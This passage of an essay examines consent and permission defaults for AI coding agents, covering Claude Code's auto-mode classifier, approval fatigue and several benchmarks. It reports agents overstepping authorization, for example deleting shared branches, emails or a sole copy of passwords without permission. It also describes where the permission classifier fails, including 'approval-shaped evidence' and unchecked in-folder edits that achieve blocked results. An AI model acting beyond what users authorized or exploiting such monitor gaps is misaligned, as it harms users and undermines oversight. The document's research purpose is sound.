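A signature shows whose account sent an approval, but not who was using the account. For irreversible steps, the UT Austin lecture's requirement of two approvers reduces this risk, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for locks with two keys. A thief who has taken over Omar's account would still need to steal a second approver's account or deceive that person.

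## How permission defaults perform in deployed AI agents

Anthropic has published error rates for two ways of handling permission in its coding agent, Claude Code: asking the user every time and having a second model decide. Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the old default, in which the agent asked for approval before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Programmers could not start a long job and walk away, because the agent would soon stop to ask for approval.

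Auto mode replaced the previous default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the new default, which lets the agent read and search files freely. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those changes. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway the decision.

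The classifier's central rule is a presumption of non-consent, which treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its incident log, is almost the same as Dana's. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

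After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user, so a mistaken block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the old permission prompts return. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, nothing the user says in auto mode is meant to count as permission. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so this part of the default is close to a conclusive presumption.

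### Consent to something else

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It had also wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

These rates depend on how strict Anthropic chose to be. Anthropic instructed a quick first check to err towards blocking, and it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check then reviews the flagged actions, which removes most of the needless blocks but lets more overeager actions through. If one action in a thousand is overeager, the slower check prevents about 81 needless blocks per thousand actions and allows about 0.1 more overeager actions. The slower check is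 therefore worth having unless an overeager action is nearly 800 times as bad as a needless block. Wiping a customer database may be that bad, but deleting Omar's branch probably isn't.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted something that looked like consent without checking that it covered the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic calls such apparent consent "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

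An outside test also found the most trouble where permission was unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the risk or the extent of the possible damage was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones. This was partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

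Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so they do not think their figures contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their April test. But a presumption matters most in hard cases, since a clear instruction leaves little for it to settle. The unchecked edits also show why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse by default, because Anthropic had exempted a whole class of actions as harmless when some of them were not.

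### People who approve almost everything

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people answering prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed.

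The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They may still be reading them, since a careful person would approve just as many if 97% were fine. The swapped commands are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because there are so many. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections are surely about poor design rather than permission, but the higher rate suggests that people think harder about one large question than about many small ones.

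There are good reasons to doubt that people in general catch 13.6% of unauthorized actions. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that it could safely interrupt customers less. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

Most importantly, the study measured whether testers and the classifier stopped dangerous commands, and someone can be good at that but poor at telling what a user has authorized. Wiping a test database is dangerous, but its owner may have asked for it. A colleague may not have agreed to have their branch archived, even though archiving it is fairly harmless.

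Anthropic's analysis of real work comes closer to measuring consent because it also includes grades for how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model did the grading.

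Other researchers have found approval fatigue too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Better code from agents might explain some of the rise, but the reviewers also wrote fewer detailed comments.

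Some prompts also show a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found this problem in 31. For instance, a user who approves a short command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains.

People do better when prompts are few and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. This probably understates how alert they were, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Many of them may have wanted the call, and an informed "yes" authorizes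 an extra action even if the original task did not.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

When the person answering is always right, asking about Omar's branch costs only k, the minutes the question takes. Suppose instead that this person approves every deletion that has the necessary consent, but stops one that lacks it only with probability c. The agent then makes a mistaken deletion with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the expected cost of asking is

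k + (1 − p)(1 − c)W

As before, losing the branch wastes 100 minutes (W), leaving it unnecessarily wastes 5 (M), and the probability of consent is 0.9 (p). With the testers' catch rate of 0.136, the expected loss from asking is k + 0.1 × 0.864 × 100, or k + 8.64 minutes, where k is the time the question takes. The expected loss from leaving the branch is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 minutes, so the agent should leave it even if the question takes no time. This is only an illustration, because the testers were judging dangerous commands, not whether a colleague had consented.

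| Who answers | Catch rate c | Expected cost of asking, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody who is always right** | 1 | k |
| **Yan's participants, approving every action** | 0.596 | 4.04 + k |
| **Anthropic's testers early in a session** | 0.17 | 8.3 + k |
| **Anthropic's testers overall** | 0.136 | 8.64 + k |
| **Anthropic's testers after fifty or more prompts** | 0.05 | 9.5 + k |

Asking is better than leaving the branch only if the person catches at least 55% of unauthorized deletions, or more if the question takes any time. Yan's participants just meet this condition if the question takes less than about 28 seconds. The testers fall far short of it, and for them asking is hardly better than deleting the branch without asking, which carries a loss of 10.

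A classifier takes none of Dana's time, but it sometimes blocks a deletion that has consent, which loses 5 minutes. At Anthropic's March error rates, deleting the branch whenever the classifier allows it has an expected loss of about 1.7 minutes, much better than leaving the branch. At the rates Ji and colleagues found for the actions the classifier checked, the expected loss is about 8.5 minutes, which is worse than leaving it. The second figure is probably the better guide here because "Clean up old branches" is a vague request. The classifier can therefore be a good substitute for asking, but only when instructions are clear.

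Asking more often does not help if it lowers c. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an agent might get better answers if it asked only about those steps. Some people also supervise agents by interrupting them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research that found experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

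### Whether agents notice that they should ask

An agent can limit its requests for permission to the steps that need it only if it recognises those steps. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In a typical case, a user named Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted a few promotional messages without asking. It overstepped because she asked only for suggestions, even though she lost nothing of value.

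The test environment made the unauthorized action technically possible, but every task could be finished without it. Agents took the unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, amount of reasoning and the software that ran the model. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the extra action was directly harmful and in 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. A safety check that looks only for harm would miss unauthorized actions that are not directly harmful.

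Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not explain the whole difference, since agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways. The simulated user was designed to refuse every unauthorized proposal, so c equals 1. A user who has already clicked through fifty prompts would refuse far fewer of them.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating permission explicitly by giving agents pairs of requests that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user had consented to. With Claude Code's permission checks turned off, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. In one cleanup task, it deleted the only copy of a set of passwords still in use along with the rubbish.

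The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, while three more permissive products, including Claude Code, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. *SNARE* (2026), a related test, found overstepping in 19.51% of its benign tasks. All these researchers looked for tasks that would lead agents to overstep, so their results can't be used as estimates of how often agents overstep in everyday jobs.

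Models are more cautious when judging an action than when carrying one out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and asked whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to perform. All ten asked the user less often when performing the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tasks also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

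The three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time when given an explicit written rule. This and the result from Qu and colleagues suggest that Dana's company could take an easy precaution by writing down that agents may not delete a colleague's unmerged work without the colleague's approval. Rules can't cover everything, though, and people disagree about the remaining cases. The three students who labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them.

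The software around the model also has to enforce the permission default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that Claude created an email draft without approval even though the user had set it to always ask. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, permission to delete files remained active in an old task after the user started a new one, contrary to the program's warning.

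### Predicting a yes

Another way to interrupt people less is to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 Americans and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with which tools, such as whether a travel service could have their passport details. They could allow or refuse the sharing, either always or just that once.

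The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model, which saw some of a person's earlier decisions, with a system that looked for people who had made similar choices. They tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants:

- It was right 85.1% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 69% of the time.
- It predicted "yes" for 15.2% of the decisions in which the person had refused.
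- It predicted "no" for 14.8% of those in which the person had agreed.
- On the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

When the predictor had none of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly worse than always guessing "yes". It was least accurate on payment details, where mistakes matter most, at 59.1%, compared with 96.2% for personal biographies. Most of its errors on payment details came from withholding details that people would have shared. It made the opposite mistake most often with social tools, where it predicted "yes" for 23.3% of the requests that people refused.

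The test also left out every answer that applied to one occasion only. More than half of all answers were of this kind, and the people who gave them were asking the assistant to check with them again. A prediction that such a person would say "yes" next time might well be correct, but acting on it would take away the choice they had asked to keep. Yan found the same preference among participants who could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

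A prediction that someone would say yes is only evidence of consent. On Bolinger's account, the person has done nothing to communicate permission for this particular act. On the attitudinal view, the prediction only makes it more likely that the person has consented. On either view, an agent that shares someone's address because it wrongly predicted they would agree has acted without permission, even if its predictions are usually accurate. OpenAI's Model Spec also distinguishes predicted decisions from real ones.

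The predictor's "yes" predictions were right 92.8% of the time. That is good enough evidence for a small matter, such as telling a cinema website which films somebody likes. It would not be enough if wrongly sharing something were twenty times as bad as wrongly withholding it, as with Omar's branch, because the threshold would then be about 95%. A predicted "no" needs much less accuracy, since the agent can simply ask.

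Past approvals are poor evidence of what a user wants if the user gave them carelessly or under a mistaken belief. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a user approves 97% of prompts without reading them, a program that always predicts "yes" will be 97% accurate but will never block a request. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when the assistant requested it and they believed it was needed. A predictor trained on those answers would learn to overshare too.

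People can consent to having a program decide for them by predicting their answers. If Dana understands how often the program is wrong and tells it to handle requests about her calendar, her instruction is real consent to its decisions, including some wrong ones. She has authorized a delegate, much as a patient does by naming someone to make medical decisions. But she can delegate only permissions that are hers to give, so the program cannot give Omar's permission to delete his branch, however well it predicts her answers.
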